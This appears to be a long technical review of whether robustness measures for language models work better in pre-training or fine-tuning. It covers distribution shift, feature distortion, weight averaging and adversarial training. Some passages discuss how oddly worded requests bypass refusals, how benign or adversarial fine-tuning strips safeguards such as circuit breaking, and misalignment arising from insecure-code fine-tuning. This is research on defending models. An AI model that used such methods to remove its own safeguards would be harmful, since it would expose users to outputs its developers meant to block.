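# Making language models robust during pre-training or during fine-tuning: what the comparisons show

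## The two training stages and what a fair comparison needs

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train the model on an enormous mixed corpus. This stage is called pre-training and takes most of the time and money. They, or others who obtain the model, then train it on a smaller and narrower set of text, which is called fine-tuning. Both stages adjust the same numbers, called the model's weights, and mostly use the same procedure. The training program measures the error on a batch of text, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, moves every weight a little, and repeats the process.

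Models trained this way have known weaknesses. A few typing errors can spoil an answer. A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request may answer an oddly worded version. Fine-tuning a model on a company's own harmless documents can remove some of its safeguards. Researchers could apply most of their measures against these failures at either stage. Experiments are needed to show where a given measure works better, and a comparison that looks reasonable can easily give the wrong answer.

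### From raw text to a finished assistant

In pre-training the text itself supplies the right answers. For a passage of tokens x₁ … x_T, training lowers the average of

−log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

over all positions t. This is a penalty for each token, given everything before it. If the network gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at 0.01 it is 4.6. The average penalty is the loss. Nobody has to label anything, so the corpus can be as large as the developer can collect or generate. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, documented every stage of a family of open models. The team pre-trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and multilingual text, and four smaller ones on about 22 trillion.

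Older models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned instead to fill in missing words. BERT's developers hid about 15% of the tokens in a passage and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. These models write running text poorly. Users add a small output layer and fine-tune the whole network for one task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. Much of the early evidence on robustness comes from models like BERT, and in those studies "fine-tuning" nearly always means training on a labelled dataset for a single task.

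Current models usually go through mid-training next. The objective stays the same, the data are more carefully selected, and the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, follows a new schedule. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for this stage. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pre-training and post-training, typically one with less data than pre-training and more than post-training. Mid-training produces the base model, which does little except continue text, so it may well respond to a question with four more questions, as on an exam paper.

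Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning). They often then train it on pairs of answers with one marked as better, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. The amount of training data varies a lot. For a model with 7 billion weights, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 3.4 billion tokens of example dialogues for the ordinary assistant and 47.6 billion for a version that writes out long reasoning. The K2 Team used 250 to 330 billion tokens.

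Users' own fine-tuning is far smaller. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports a typical small run, which made three passes over 10,000 instruction examples (about 1.75 million tokens) on one graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. One pass is more than twelve million times smaller than 22 trillion tokens. Some users instead do continual pre-training, which means training a finished pre-trained model further on general text with the original objective.

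### Robust to what?

"Robustness" covers two properties here. Input robustness means keeping performance or safe behaviour when the input is noisy, unusual or chosen by an adversary. Robustness to later training means keeping a capability or safeguard after the model is trained further. That training may be done without harmful intent (benign fine-tuning) or to restore an ability or behaviour that the developer removed (adversarial fine-tuning). In both cases the danger is forgetting, where loss on earlier material rises, or scores fall, after training on new material.

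A safeguard can provide one of these properties without the other. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested two safeguards against knowledge of dual-use biology. One was filtering the relevant documents out of the corpus, and the other was circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that disrupts the network's internal activity when it processes harmful text. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it, while circuit breaking largely prevented this. When they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working but filtering remained as effective as before, so either test alone would have led to a different recommendation.

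The two properties also interact. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2025) compared checkpoints of two models on 18 datasets and found that supervised fine-tuning made the models more sensitive to the wording of evaluation prompts, while further pre-training made them less sensitive. So fine-tuning can reduce input robustness even when it is only meant to improve performance on a task.

### What a developer can change

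A robustness intervention is a change to the data, the objective or the optimiser that is meant to keep behaviour good when inputs or weights change. Most obviously, developers can change the data by removing documents, adding new ones, or moving them to a different point in training. A person can read a fair share of a fine-tuning dataset, but a pre-training corpus runs to hundreds of millions of documents, so only an automatic filter can cover it. During fine-tuning, developers can also mix in some of the old general text to limit forgetting, which is called replay.

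Labelling the training data is a second way to intervene. Fine-tuning data usually come with labels, but raw web text has none, so labels for pre-training have to be added automatically. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses an automatic scorer to rate each sentence or line of code, then puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still trains on the bad text, but its users start every generation from the "good" marker.

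The training objective can change too. The same researchers tried a version that lowers the probability of badly scored text instead of raising it, as the standard objective does. Adversarial training also changes the objective, by training the model on inputs altered to be as damaging as possible.

The remaining factor is the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, along with settings such as the learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Choices made in one stage can affect the other. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that the learning rate schedule used in pre-training affects how well the model fine-tunes afterwards. Some optimisers are also designed to find flat regions, where the loss barely changes if the weights move.

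### Why the stage might matter at all

If training were simply a matter of how many examples a model had processed, the stage would make no difference. Researchers have offered several reasons why it does:

1. Features, the patterns that a network detects in text, form early, and later training mostly reuses them.
2. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way from where pre-training left them.
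3. What a model never learned is harder to restore than what later training suppressed.
4. Small labelled datasets invite shortcuts, cues that predict the label in that dataset and fail elsewhere.
5. The latest training overwrites some of the earlier training.

Several of these could be true at once, and they don't all favour the same stage. If later training overwrites earlier training, it is better to make the model robust late, unless the model will be trained further, which would overwrite the late measure too.

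There is decent evidence that later training reuses what a model already has. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task, defined as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model's weights. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so they searched for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. That seems too little to contain an ability such as mathematical reasoning, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights. But base models needed megabytes to gigabytes of adaptation to reach their best scores, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. This suggests that post-training makes existing abilities much easier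 to reach, even though it may add little knowledge.

There is also good evidence that the weights move only a short distance, at least in ordinary fine-tuning. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) measures the change relative to the overall size (the norm) of the weights. Preference training changed them by 0.01% to 0.1%, supervised fine-tuning by about 10%, and a stretch of pre-training by a third. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base models with their assistant versions and reports average changes from 0.6% in one Mistral model to about 16% in the Llama 3.2 series.

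A small change to the weights can have a large effect if it goes in the right direction. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, preference-training updates shifted the models' outputs 400 to 23,000 times as much as a random change of the same size would have. Some fine-tuning also changes the weights a lot. Altaf measured the cosine between the weights before and after fine-tuning, which is 1 when they point the same way. It was at least 0.99 for the assistant models but only 0.20 to 0.60 for mathematics and coding specialists, which had trained on far more data. An argument that assumes fine-tuning barely changes the weights may not apply to post-training runs of 300 billion tokens.

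Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, write that fine-tuning often puts a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability itself intact. The distinction between suppressing an ability and never learning it draws on this image. An attacker only has to remove the wrapper to recover a suppressed ability, but has to teach the model an ability it never learned.

A model can learn shortcuts from a small dataset. If every negative review happens to mention a refund, for example, the model can score perfectly by looking for that word. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes such correlations to curated data. It proposes to stop fine-tuning from adding new reliance on the cue without deleting the underlying feature, which the pre-trained model may need for legitimate purposes. On this account, a larger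 and more varied corpus should help because fewer cues hold across all of it.

At least one theoretical argument favours acting late, though. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses what happens when a simplified model's reliance on a misleading cue is removed and training continues. Because the cue lowers the loss on the training data, the reliance grows back, and it returns in full if training runs to convergence. When the cue overlaps with legitimate features, a short run can end before the reliance returns, because the model first recovers part of its lost accuracy through those features and only later shifts its weight back to the cue. If real models behave like this, a long pre-training run would undo a one-off correction, while a brief fine-tuning run would preserve it.

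### Four arms, matched budgets, two tests

To find out whether a measure works better in pre-training or fine-tuning, researchers need at least four versions of the model: one with the measure at neither stage, one with it only in pre-training, one with it only in fine-tuning, and one with it at both. The first is the baseline, and the last shows whether applying the measure a second time adds anything. O'Brien and colleagues trained all four versions, but they used filtering in pre-training and circuit breaking in fine-tuning, so their design is better suited to studying how safeguards combine than to studying timing.

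A fair comparison must also be budget-matched, meaning that the models train on the same number of tokens or use the same compute. Filtering makes the corpus smaller, so O'Brien and colleagues had the filtered models go through their remaining text slightly more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

Even when models train on the same total number of tokens, they can receive different amounts of feedback. Korbak and colleagues trained every model on 3.32 billion tokens, with good-or-bad feedback present throughout, only in the last 50%, or only in roughly the last 10%. The model with feedback throughout got about ten times as much of it as the model in the last group. We therefore can't tell from this design whether the early start or the larger amount of feedback helped, and the researchers themselves tied the quality of the result to the quantity of feedback. They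 did give fine-tuning more than its usual share of the training budget, which they put at between 0.1% and 1.6%.

In one experiment in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained every model exactly once on the same specialised dataset and varied only how the data was split between pre-training and post-training. This separates the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of data. However, a developer with plenty of data could use the full dataset at both stages, which this experiment does not test.

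The last requirement is to test twice, once when training ends and again after further fine-tuning. An invented example shows why. A developer has a fixed stock of safety dialogues and trains four copies of a model, one of which gets half the stock at each stage. The developer measures each copy's attack success rate, the share of 500 harmful requests with which it complies, then fine-tunes all four on harmless customer-service transcripts and repeats the test.

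| Where the safety dialogues went (all figures invented) | Attack success rate at once | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 60% | 62% |
| Pre-training only | 24% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning only | 6% | 51% |
| Half in each | 10% | 22% |

When tested immediately, the fine-tuned copy is easily the best and the pre-trained copy is the worst of the three treated copies. After training on the customer-service transcripts, the pre-trained copy is ahead of the fine-tuned one by 23 percentage points, and the fine-tuned copy is not much better than the untreated one. The split copy, which was between the other two in the first test, is now the best. The untreated copy's rate rose by only two points, so the fine-tuned copy's rise from 6% to 51% is almost entirely due to lost protection, not to a general tendency of customer-service text to make models compliant.

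How seriously to take gaps of this size depends on the noise. With 500 requests, sampling error alone is about two percentage points either way when the measured rate is 6%, and four when it is 28%. Results also vary between training runs, and researchers can estimate that variation only by training again from another random start. Such repeat runs are routine for fine-tuning, but hardly anyone can afford them for pre-training.

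Reversals like this do happen outside invented tables. When Feng and colleagues moved more of a fixed stock of music data into pre-training, the models did worse on music right after post-training and better on it once a later round of chemistry fine-tuning was over. The choice of test can change the ranking as well. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned their models on benign data and then looked for the best starting point for safety measures. Under standard sampling it was about 20% of the way into pre-training. With another way of generating text, called SafeBeam, it was the very beginning. (A later start also tends to mean less safety data in total, so here again timing and dose can get mixed up.)

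### What the same measure costs at each stage

Suppose a measure makes every training step take 50% longer. Adversarial training slows steps in this way, often by more, because it has to search for a damaging input before each update. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives enough detail to estimate the cost. Pre-training its 32-billion-weight model, including mid-training, took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, and post-training took about nine. At two dollars per chip-hour, the whole project cost $2.75 million. The slower steps would add over three weeks and roughly $1.2 million to pre-training, and four or five days and about $0.2 million to post-training. Someone who fine-tunes for an hour on a single chip would pay one dollar more.

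A developer with a fixed budget would have to train on fewer tokens instead. If each step takes 50% longer, the budget covers only two thirds as many steps, so the model would train on about 3.7 trillion tokens rather than 5.5 trillion. Matching compute is therefore a much harder test than matching tokens, which ignores the extra computation a slow measure needs. When compute is matched, the measure has to beat a plain model trained on 50% more text.

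Measures that act on the data avoid most of this because they are applied only once, before training starts. The classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' filter used an estimated 0.83% of the compute that went into training the model. Anyone who later builds on a model trained on the filtered data gets the benefit without repeating the filtering, while a fine-tuning measure has to be repeated in every new fine-tuning run.

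Experiments also take more compute at the pre-training stage. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) points out that researchers must do a full post-training run after every change to the pre-training corpus before they can measure its effect on the finished assistant. The paper proposes a workaround called grafting, in which they train a small weight update on the pre-trained model and then add it to the existing assistant.

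Most researchers use small models to save money. Korbak and colleagues used models with 124 million weights, and Feng and colleagues mainly used models with 135 million, pre-trained on about 10 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' model, with 6.9 billion weights, is one of the more expensive. The small models are also trained on far fewer tokens per weight. Korbak and colleagues used about 27, close to the ratio that gets the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, whereas the K2 Team's 7-billion-weight model had about 3,000. Almost nobody can afford to test whether a ranking of stages at 27 tokens per weight still holds at 3,000, and it might not if features form early and become harder to change with long training.

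## New kinds of data and misleading cues

A distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a model trained on and the data it later receives. For example, a classifier trained on short reviews by professional critics will eventually get a long one by an amateur. Such shifts are a fairly mild test of input robustness because, unlike adversarial perturbations, the inputs are not chosen to cause errors. Even so, broad pre-training helps a great deal with some shifts and hardly at all with others, and fine-tuning can undo part of the benefit.

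### What pre-training added in 2020

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared 13 models on seven datasets. They trained each model on one source of text, then tested it on that source and on a related one. Some were older designs in which only the word vectors (a list of numbers for each word) were pre-trained on a large corpus, and the rest of the network started from scratch. The others were BERT and its relatives, in which every layer was pre-trained before fine-tuning.

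In one task the models rated how similar two sentences are in meaning, and the score was the correlation with the correct ratings, times 100. A model that averages word vectors fell from 61 on image captions to 6 on video captions. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads word by word, fell from 76 to 38. BERT fell only from 92 to 90, and RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but about ten times as much pre-training text, stayed at 94. Some shifts were harder, and RoBERTa dropped from 91 on headlines to 76 on another kind of news sentence. The pre-trained models were also better at detecting text that didn't belong. When set to catch 95% of the out-of-place texts, a model that counts words wrongly flagged 88% of ordinary film reviews, while BERT wrongly flagged 33%.

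Larger versions of BERT did not narrow the gap in performance between familiar and shifted data, but RoBERTa often did, which Hendrycks and colleagues credited to the size and variety of its pre-training corpus. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because BERT was more robust than models using word vectors, even though it was trained on roughly 3 billion tokens and one set of word vectors on about 840 billion. But BERT also differs from an LSTM in architecture, and this comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training.

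*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) compares pre-trained models with a BERT that started from random weights. Spurious correlations are misleading cues that models use as shortcuts. The main training set, MNLI, has 393,000 pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second. When the sentences share most of their words, the first usually implies the second, so a model can score well by counting shared words. The HANS test set contains pairs where this shortcut fails. For instance, "The judge who thanked the lawyer left" doesn't imply "The lawyer left". The randomly started BERT scored 49.9% on HANS, which is chance. The pre-trained BERT scored 62.5%, and the large RoBERTa 77.1%.

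Tu and colleagues found that pre-training made the models much better at learning from a few counterexamples to the cue, but did not teach them enough grammar to ignore the cue without those examples. MNLI contains 727 pairs that contradict the cue completely. The researchers deleted non-implications from the training set, starting with the pairs that shared the most words. Once they had deleted 6.4% of the training set, most of the pre-trained models were close to chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of random pairs made no difference.

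How many counterexamples pre-trained models need depends on the pattern. In a second task, spotting paraphrases, the training set had 247 counterexamples among 364,000 pairs. Pre-training gave almost no benefit. BERT scored 36.1% on the hard cases, below the 40.6% of the version trained from scratch. The sentences in this task are longer and the differences between them subtler. Even when trained directly on nearly 12,000 hard pairs, the models had trouble reaching 90%, though they quickly reached 100% on HANS with the same number of HANS pairs.

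### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

A model that does better on familiar data usually does better on shifted data too. Across image classifiers the relationship is so regular that one score predicts the other. Effective robustness is whatever accuracy a model has beyond that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_familiar(f))

Here β is a curve fitted to the scores of ordinary models. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues fitted it in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) after converting each accuracy a into log(a/(1 − a)), which turns the curve into a straight line. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, and ImageNetV2, a newer test set that other researchers collected in the same way. By their fit, a model that scores 80% on ImageNet should score 68.8% on ImageNetV2, so one that scores 72% on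 ImageNetV2 instead has 3.2 points of effective robustness. A model that scores 60% on ImageNet and 50% on ImageNetV2 has 2.9 points, even though it is far worse on both tests.

Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned image models, not language models, and measured effective robustness after every pass through the data. Effective robustness is accuracy on shifted images beyond what accuracy on familiar images predicts. In models pre-trained on large image collections, it rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning, and then fell. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, although some remained on ObjectNet (everyday objects in varied scenes) and ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions). Models that started from random weights never had a significant amount. Accuracy on shifted images kept rising even as effective robustness fell, but more slowly than the gains on familiar images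 predicted, so a developer who stops at the peak gives up accuracy on both kinds of image.

The researchers tried replay as a remedy, mixing old ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data. Without replay, fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had reduced one model's ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. With replay, the model kept 63% accuracy but retained no more effective robustness than without it.

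A larger pre-training corpus raised the peak in these experiments, but it doesn't guarantee a good result after fine-tuning. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB, again for image models. They fine-tuned each model on one of eight variants of ImageNet and tested it on the other seven. Before fine-tuning, a model pre-trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, had an average accuracy of 61.5% across the eight variants, compared with 57.8% for a model pre-trained on a smaller, curated collection. But after fine-tuning on small datasets, the models pre-trained on the largest corpora lost more accuracy and ended up behind those pre-trained on smaller ones. Among CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions, this collapse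 grew with the size of the corpus. It didn't occur in other models, so it may be a property of CLIP and not of large corpora in general.

Recent language models show a similar rise and fall. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a game in which the player combines the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in the training examples, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the shifted test. Accuracy under the new rule peaked early and then declined, while accuracy under the familiar rule kept improving. An earlier paper with the same lead author, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), reports that the decline was from 17.5% to 9.0% for Llama and from 19.7% to 17.1% for Qwen.

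The same thing happened outside card games. Jin, Luan and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on worked reasoning problems and tested it on mathematics and on six other benchmarks, which cover areas such as general knowledge, following instructions and safety. Its average on the six benchmarks peaked early at 55.3. Between that peak and the end of fine-tuning, this average fell to 51.1, while its average on mathematics tests rose from 59.7 to 62.5. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised the average on the six benchmarks to 54.6, slightly below the peak.

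Some of these declines are probably luck, because the researchers chose the peak as the best of many checkpoints on the same test that then shows the decline. The loss curves are harder to dismiss as luck, because in both models the loss on shifted card problems fell for about 100 steps and then rose above its starting value. This outcome is also worse than the one Andreassen and colleagues described, since here accuracy itself fell, not just the amount by which it exceeded a prediction.

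Tu and colleagues had found instead that longer fine-tuning helps. BERT's accuracy on familiar MNLI data levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The results probably differ because MNLI contained counterexamples, which BERT learned late. The card-game examples contained no hand in which a king counts as 13, so further training could only reinforce the model's tendency to count it as 10.

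### Why fine-tuning damages good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proposed a mechanism, feature distortion. They too worked with image models. Their argument splits the network into the layers that compute features, which come from pre-training, and a new output layer with random weights. It runs as follows:

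1. The random output layer makes large errors on the first batches.
2. Training reduces those errors by changing all the layers at once, so large gradients reach the features, although there was little wrong with them.
3. The gradients change the features only in directions that the fine-tuning data cover.
4. The output layer adapts to the changed features. On shifted inputs, whose features have changed less, it gives wrong answers.

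Suppose, for example, that the right answer is always x₁ + x₂ and the model has already learned the feature h = x₁ + x₂ in pre-training. The model's output is v·h, so fine-tuning only needs to set v to 1. In every fine-tuning example, x₂ is 0. If the developer trains v alone, it reaches 1 and the model is right on all inputs. If the developer trains everything, starting from v = 0 with very small steps, the feature's weight on x₁ grows along with v. Training stops when v is about 0.79 and that weight is about 1.27, because their product is then 1 and the model gets every example right. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ was always 0. Given an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model therefore outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

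Kumar and colleagues proved that in two-layer linear networks this error is present at every moment of fine-tuning, provided the pre-trained features are good and the shift is large. Stopping early therefore doesn't remove it. Their remedy is to train the output layer alone first, and only then the whole network. By that time the output layer makes few errors, so the features hardly have to move. They tested this on ten distribution shifts, with the following average accuracies:

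| What the researchers trained | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| The output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| The output layer first, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The third method takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, but it changed the features less than a tenth as much in a test on animal photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the features of familiar inputs more than those of shifted ones, as predicted, but only by about 13%. When the shifted data closely resembled the familiar data, training the whole network did better than training only the output layer, by 92.3% to 82.7% in one case.

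How far this argument applies to language models depends on how developers fine-tune them. It applies directly to a BERT-style classifier, which gets a new random output layer. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) analyses the two-step method for language models. But a developer who turns a base model into an assistant normally keeps the output layer from pre-training, which removes the original source of the large errors.

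Large early errors can still arise if the new text is unlike anything in the corpus. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much a language model can forget in one training step. With a constant learning rate, this limit is highest when the loss is high, which is typically at the beginning. The paper proposes adapting the learning rate to the loss to keep the limit constant. This fits the advice to begin gently, though the actual forgetting may be lower than the limit.

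### Averaging the old and new weights

Some of the lost robustness is recoverable after fine-tuning, at almost no cost. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, took the weights before fine-tuning, θ₀, and after it, θ₁, and mixed them:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

At α = 0 the averaged model is the pre-trained one, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. Accuracy stayed high along the straight line between them. Averaging all the layers of two unrelated networks typically gives a model that does no better than random weights, but here the fine-tuned model started from the pre-trained one. With CLIP models, Wortsman and colleagues gained 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods on five shifted versions of ImageNet, and 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. The midpoint, α = 0.5, was close to the best choice in most of their experiments.

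*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a nearly complete recovery in an image-text model fine-tuned to recognise one collection of bird species. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on those birds from 88.8 to 91.1 and lowered its score on a separate set of birds from 82.9 to 71.6. The midpoint model scored 91.5 and 82.3, so it kept the whole gain and recovered all but 0.6 points of the loss. This means the fine-tuned weights still held most of the older ability.

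Hwang and colleagues compared the remedies on a model with a relatively small pre-training set. Ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the other seven datasets by 1.3 points, training the output layer first raised it by 2.3, and interpolation raised it by 3.6. For the LAION-2B models, however, training only the output layer worked best.

Averaging also works in language models, although the published test measured something slightly different. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Gemma and Qwen models on mathematics problems. A single answer became more likely to be right, but the chance that at least one of many answers was right soon started to fall, because the model kept producing the same solution. Averaging the final weights with those saved after one pass through the training data almost completely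 reversed the fall and also improved single answers. The earlier weights were already fine-tuned, so this differs from averaging with the pre-trained weights, and most of the tests used familiar kinds of problem.

In *ORBIT*, Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to retrieve items by generating their identifiers. The model quickly lost general language abilities, and the loss was greater the further its weights moved from their original values. Their method monitors this distance and, whenever it exceeds a set maximum, uses averaging to bring the weights back toward those values.

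### Gaps and biases in the fine-tuning data

All these remedies protect what the model gained from pre-training, so they can only help where that is useful. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that pre-training helps when a model must extrapolate to something absent from the fine-tuning data, such as night-time photographs when all the examples were taken by day. They claim that it does not help when the model meets nothing new but has learned a bad rule from biased fine-tuning data. For example, if 90% of the cats were indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, a model can learn to tell them apart by their surroundings.

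They begin with logistic regression, the simplest kind of classifier, which has one weight per input feature. Suppose the fine-tuning examples vary only in some directions, and training runs until the loss is as low as possible. Then the final weights are

w_final = w_data + (the part of w_start perpendicular to the data)

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. Where those data reach, they completely determine the model's behaviour; elsewhere, the starting weights stay unchanged. Kumar and colleagues show that when there is a second layer, the old features also survive outside the data, but the output layer that uses them has adapted to different features.

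Experiments on image models agreed with the theorem. In one, the researchers gave the training pictures a colour tint that depended on the label, then broke that link in the test. Pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness to this change, but they had a lot when the tint was random and appeared only in the test. Existing test sets showed the same contrast. Some of 55 pre-trained models did much better than predicted on sketches of ImageNet objects, but none beat the prediction by more than 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, whose pictures look like the training set.

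Tu and colleagues found that pre-trained models resisted a biased training set, which seems to contradict this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that learning a rule from a few counterexamples is itself extrapolation. That seems right, because the theorem covers the case where the data fully determine what the model should learn, and 727 sentence pairs are far from enough to determine how to treat every other pair of that kind. With no counterexamples, pre-training stopped helping, as the theorem would suggest.

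A developer can therefore fix a bias with surprisingly little data. CelebA is a large set of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A pre-trained model fine-tuned on all of it was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch, which did badly on blond men. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built a set of just 64 pictures, pairing each photograph with a copy edited to show the other hair colour, so that only hair predicted the label. Fine-tuning the same pre-trained model on these made it both accurate and robust. Every picture was of a woman, but the model had already learned what it needed to handle men during pre-training. Models trained from scratch on such pairs were also robust, but needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy.

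Pre-training helped on satellite images from later years, and so did retraining the output layer on data balanced by region. The two measures helped mostly on different images, and their benefits added up, since combining them corrected most of the errors that either had corrected alone.

The evidence on biased data is thinner for language models, but it supports the same conclusion. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) reports tests in which a misleading cue appeared in either 10% or 90% of the post-training data. On one instruction-following task, with preference training on pairs of answers, accuracy was lower at 90% than at 10% by 1.6 points for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, 3.2 points for one with 8 billion and 4.2 points for one with 70 billion. These are small differences on a single task, so they don't show that larger models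 are more vulnerable, but they give no sign that size protects them.

Correcting the problem during fine-tuning has worked in at least one serious case. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code can make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* treats this as another shortcut. Its method stops a model from becoming more reliant on a cue during fine-tuning. In a coding model with 32 billion weights, this eliminated the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's coding performance.

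If Cohen-Wang and colleagues are right, developers should prepare a model for unfamiliar inputs by starting with broad pre-training and fine-tuning gently. To deal with a misleading cue, they should focus on the fine-tuning data. But pre-training corpora also contain misleading cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) uses post-training to weaken the cues a model already relies on, and also tries to keep fine-tuning from adding new ones.

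## Adversarial training in pre-training and in fine-tuning

Inputs chosen by an attacker are a harder test than a distribution shift. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack on Yelp reviews that lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 6.8%. The standard defence is adversarial training, which language researchers had applied almost only in fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues were among the first to try it in pre-training too.

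### Training on the worst nearby input

Instead of the average loss on the training examples, adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst slightly altered version of each one:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input, y for the right answer, δ for the alteration and ε for the largest alteration allowed. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. (Sharpness-aware training, the subject of a later section, has the same form but alters the weights instead of the input.)

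No formula gives the worst δ, so programs search for it with projected gradient descent (PGD). They calculate which change to the input would raise the loss fastest, move δ a short way in that direction, pull it back if it passes the limit, and repeat. Each repetition takes another run through the network. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) estimate in *FreeLB* that a thorough search takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

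Adversarial training comes from work on images, where a program can make a pixel very slightly brighter. A program can't make such a small change to a sentence, because there is nothing halfway between "good" and "great". It could try out synonyms instead, but there are far too many combinations. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) count an average of 6¹⁰⁸ possible versions of a single film review. A swap that looks harmless may also change what the sentence means, which makes the label wrong.

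Most researchers therefore alter the vectors, called embeddings, that the model's first layer produces from the tokens. Embeddings can be moved by any amount in any direction. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes the attack strictly stronger than one limited to real words, since it can reach points that match no word. But that depends on how far the embeddings may move. Liu and colleagues allowed each number in an embedding to change by up to 0.00001. BERT's embeddings have 768 numbers, so the whole embedding moves by less than 0.0003, far too little to turn a word into its synonym. This kind of training teaches the model to give similar outputs when a text's embeddings change slightly, and it's an open question how much that helps against an attacker who replaces words.

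### The ALUM algorithm

Liu and colleagues call their method ALUM. It minimises

E [ ℓ(f(x; θ), y) + α · max_δ ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), f(x; θ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far the model's prediction moves when δ is added to the embeddings, and the weight α sets how much this counts. The label y doesn't appear in the second term, because the model's own prediction on the unaltered text takes its place. This variant is known as virtual adversarial training. For each batch of text, the program does the following:

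1. It adds a little random noise δ to the embeddings.
2. It compares the predictions with and without δ, and calculates which change to δ would increase the difference fastest.
3. It moves δ in that direction and cuts it back to the limit ε.
4. It calculates how the weights should change to reduce the ordinary loss plus α times the difference that remains at the new δ.
5. It updates the weights.

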